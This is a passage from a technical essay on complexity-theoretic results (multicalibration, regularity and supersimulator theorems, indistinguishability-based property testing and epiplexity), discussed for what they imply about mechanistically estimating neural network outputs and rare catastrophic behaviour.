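For example, if the auditors have 1,000 neurons and the networks have exactly minimal loss, keeping every correlation below 0.1 requires excluding at most 100,200 sizes, but keeping them below 0.001 may require excluding about a billion.

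Błasiok and colleagues emphasise that their theorem is about networks with nearly minimal loss, not whichever network gradient descent finds. They also knew of no experiments that measured the multicalibration of large networks trained on massive datasets.

Even if ordinary training did achieve this, it would make the network's errors look random, whereas ARC wants to presume that its activations are independent. The XOR network makes no errors, so it is perfectly multicalibrated against auditors of every size. But its two hidden units are dependent, and a simple test can distinguish them from independent ones with an advantage of 1/8.

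Random-looking errors may even be a sign of structured activations. If some test correlates with the errors, training can reduce the loss by building that test into the network. The errors then no longer correlate with the test, because the network now computes it.

Błasiok and colleagues also cite a 2019 result that retraining a network's last layer makes its errors uncorrelated with each activation in the previous layer. For example, with squared loss and a last layer that only takes a weighted sum, the derivative of the loss with respect to a weight is proportional to the mean product of the error and the corresponding activation, so this mean must be 0 at the minimum. But this doesn't limit how strongly two activations depend on each other.

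Random-looking errors are still useful for one estimate, the network's loss. Since y is 0 or 1,

(y − f)² = f(1 − f) + (y − f)(1 − 2f).

If the predictions are calibrated, the last term averages to about 0, so the loss is approximately the mean of f(1 − f), which we can calculate without labels. For the XOR network, this gives the correct loss, 0. But we still need the distribution of the predictions, which depends on how the activations combine. If we presume the two hidden units are independent, the output is −1 with probability 1/16, and the formula gives an impossible loss of −1/8.

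### Finding the description and paying for it

Constructing h for a real network would take a lot of computation. If the tests are as large as the network's later layers, and ε is 0.05, h may combine as many as 400 of them. Evaluating h on one input would then take about as much computation as running those layers 400 times. With 400 random inputs, plain sampling would already estimate the mean of an output that lies between −1 and 1, with a typical error of at most 0.05. Constructing h is therefore worthwhile only if the algorithm stops early or we can reuse h for many estimates. For a catastrophe with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, ε would have to be below 10⁻¹⁸, and the bound would allow more than 10³⁶ steps.

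The algorithm also requires finding a correlated test at every step. The constant function 1 is an obvious first test, but its correlation with g is the mean of g, which is the number we wanted to estimate if g is the network's output. We could measure the correlations by sampling, but then the estimate would no longer be mechanistic. And if the network contains a hidden key, an efficient search could end with structure still in the remainder.

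In general, h must also be more complex than the tests it fools. Trevisan and colleagues show this by choosing g at random from a family of functions with limited independence. For a suitable family, no circuit of size s has correlation above 0.1 with g, but a moderately larger circuit computes g exactly. That larger circuit is therefore a test that distinguishes g from any h of size s.

Dwork and Tankala (2025) avoid this limit in *Supersimulators* by letting the size of h depend on g. They run almost the same algorithm but enlarge the class of tests after each step, so that it always includes circuits of size sᵏ, where s is the current size limit on h. A successful test reduces the squared error by almost as much as before, regardless of its size. The algorithm therefore still stops, after at most 33 steps for ε = 0.1, and the final h fools tests far larger than itself.

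The earlier counterexample doesn't rule this out, because its g was chosen to defeat every h of one particular size, and a large enough h could compute that g exactly. Dwork and Tankala note that their result was implicit in the construction Dwork and her colleagues designed for testers that read a program's code.

For k = 100 and ε = 0.1, Dwork and Tankala guarantee only that s lies between n and n^(10³⁰⁰), where n is the number of input bits. The later layers of a particular network have a fixed size, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that some h smaller than those layers will fool them.

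The longer paper that replaced it, *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2025), applies supersimulators to an observer that sees only a few examples. Suppose a small circuit, the tester, receives m random inputs, each labelled by an unknown function, and has to decide whether that function has some property. The paper proves that the property is essentially determined by the function's averages on the parts of some fixed partition of the inputs. A circuit at most 2^(O(m)) times as large as the tester can identify which part an input belongs to.

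One could therefore shuffle the labels within each part without changing the answer, much as causal scrubbing shuffles activations among inputs that a hypothesis treats as equivalent. The theorem guarantees that such a partition exists, but it may have 2^(2^(O(m))) parts. Even if the hidden constant were 1, the bound for ten examples would be 2¹⁰²⁴ parts.

### Structure that a limited learner can extract

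The regularity theorem starts with a chosen class of tests and gives a description that satisfies them. One can instead start with a learner that has limited computing time and ask how much of its data is structure. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of this. Among the models that run within the time limit, it selects the one that gives the shortest total description of the data, counting both the model and whatever the model fails to predict. The information in that model is called *epiplexity*, and the unpredictable rest is called *time-bounded entropy*.

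To a learner without the seed, the output of a good pseudorandom generator is almost entirely time-bounded entropy. So are pictures with randomly shuffled pixels. The original pictures have higher epiplexity, because a model can learn reusable features from them. Finzi and his colleagues suggest estimating epiplexity roughly from a training run by taking the area under the loss curve and above its final level.

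Unlike sophistication, epiplexity accounts for running time, so the useful description can be much longer than the process that generated the data. In the Game of Life, a learner with unlimited time could run the short rule that governs the cells, but one that can't run it for enough steps has to learn the patterns that emerge, such as the small shapes that move across the grid and collide. Finzi and colleagues argue that the limited learner's model can therefore contain more structure than the rule, and they make a similar point about AlphaZero. Such cases are a problem for any plan that needs a description to be both short and fast to use.

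Epiplexity also differs from the regularity theorem in what it counts as random. Suppose a dependence takes 200 bits to describe but saves only 100 bits in encoding the data. The shortest total description leaves it out, so it counts as random. A later layer could still have weights that detect it, because training may have found those weights while reducing the loss on a much larger dataset.
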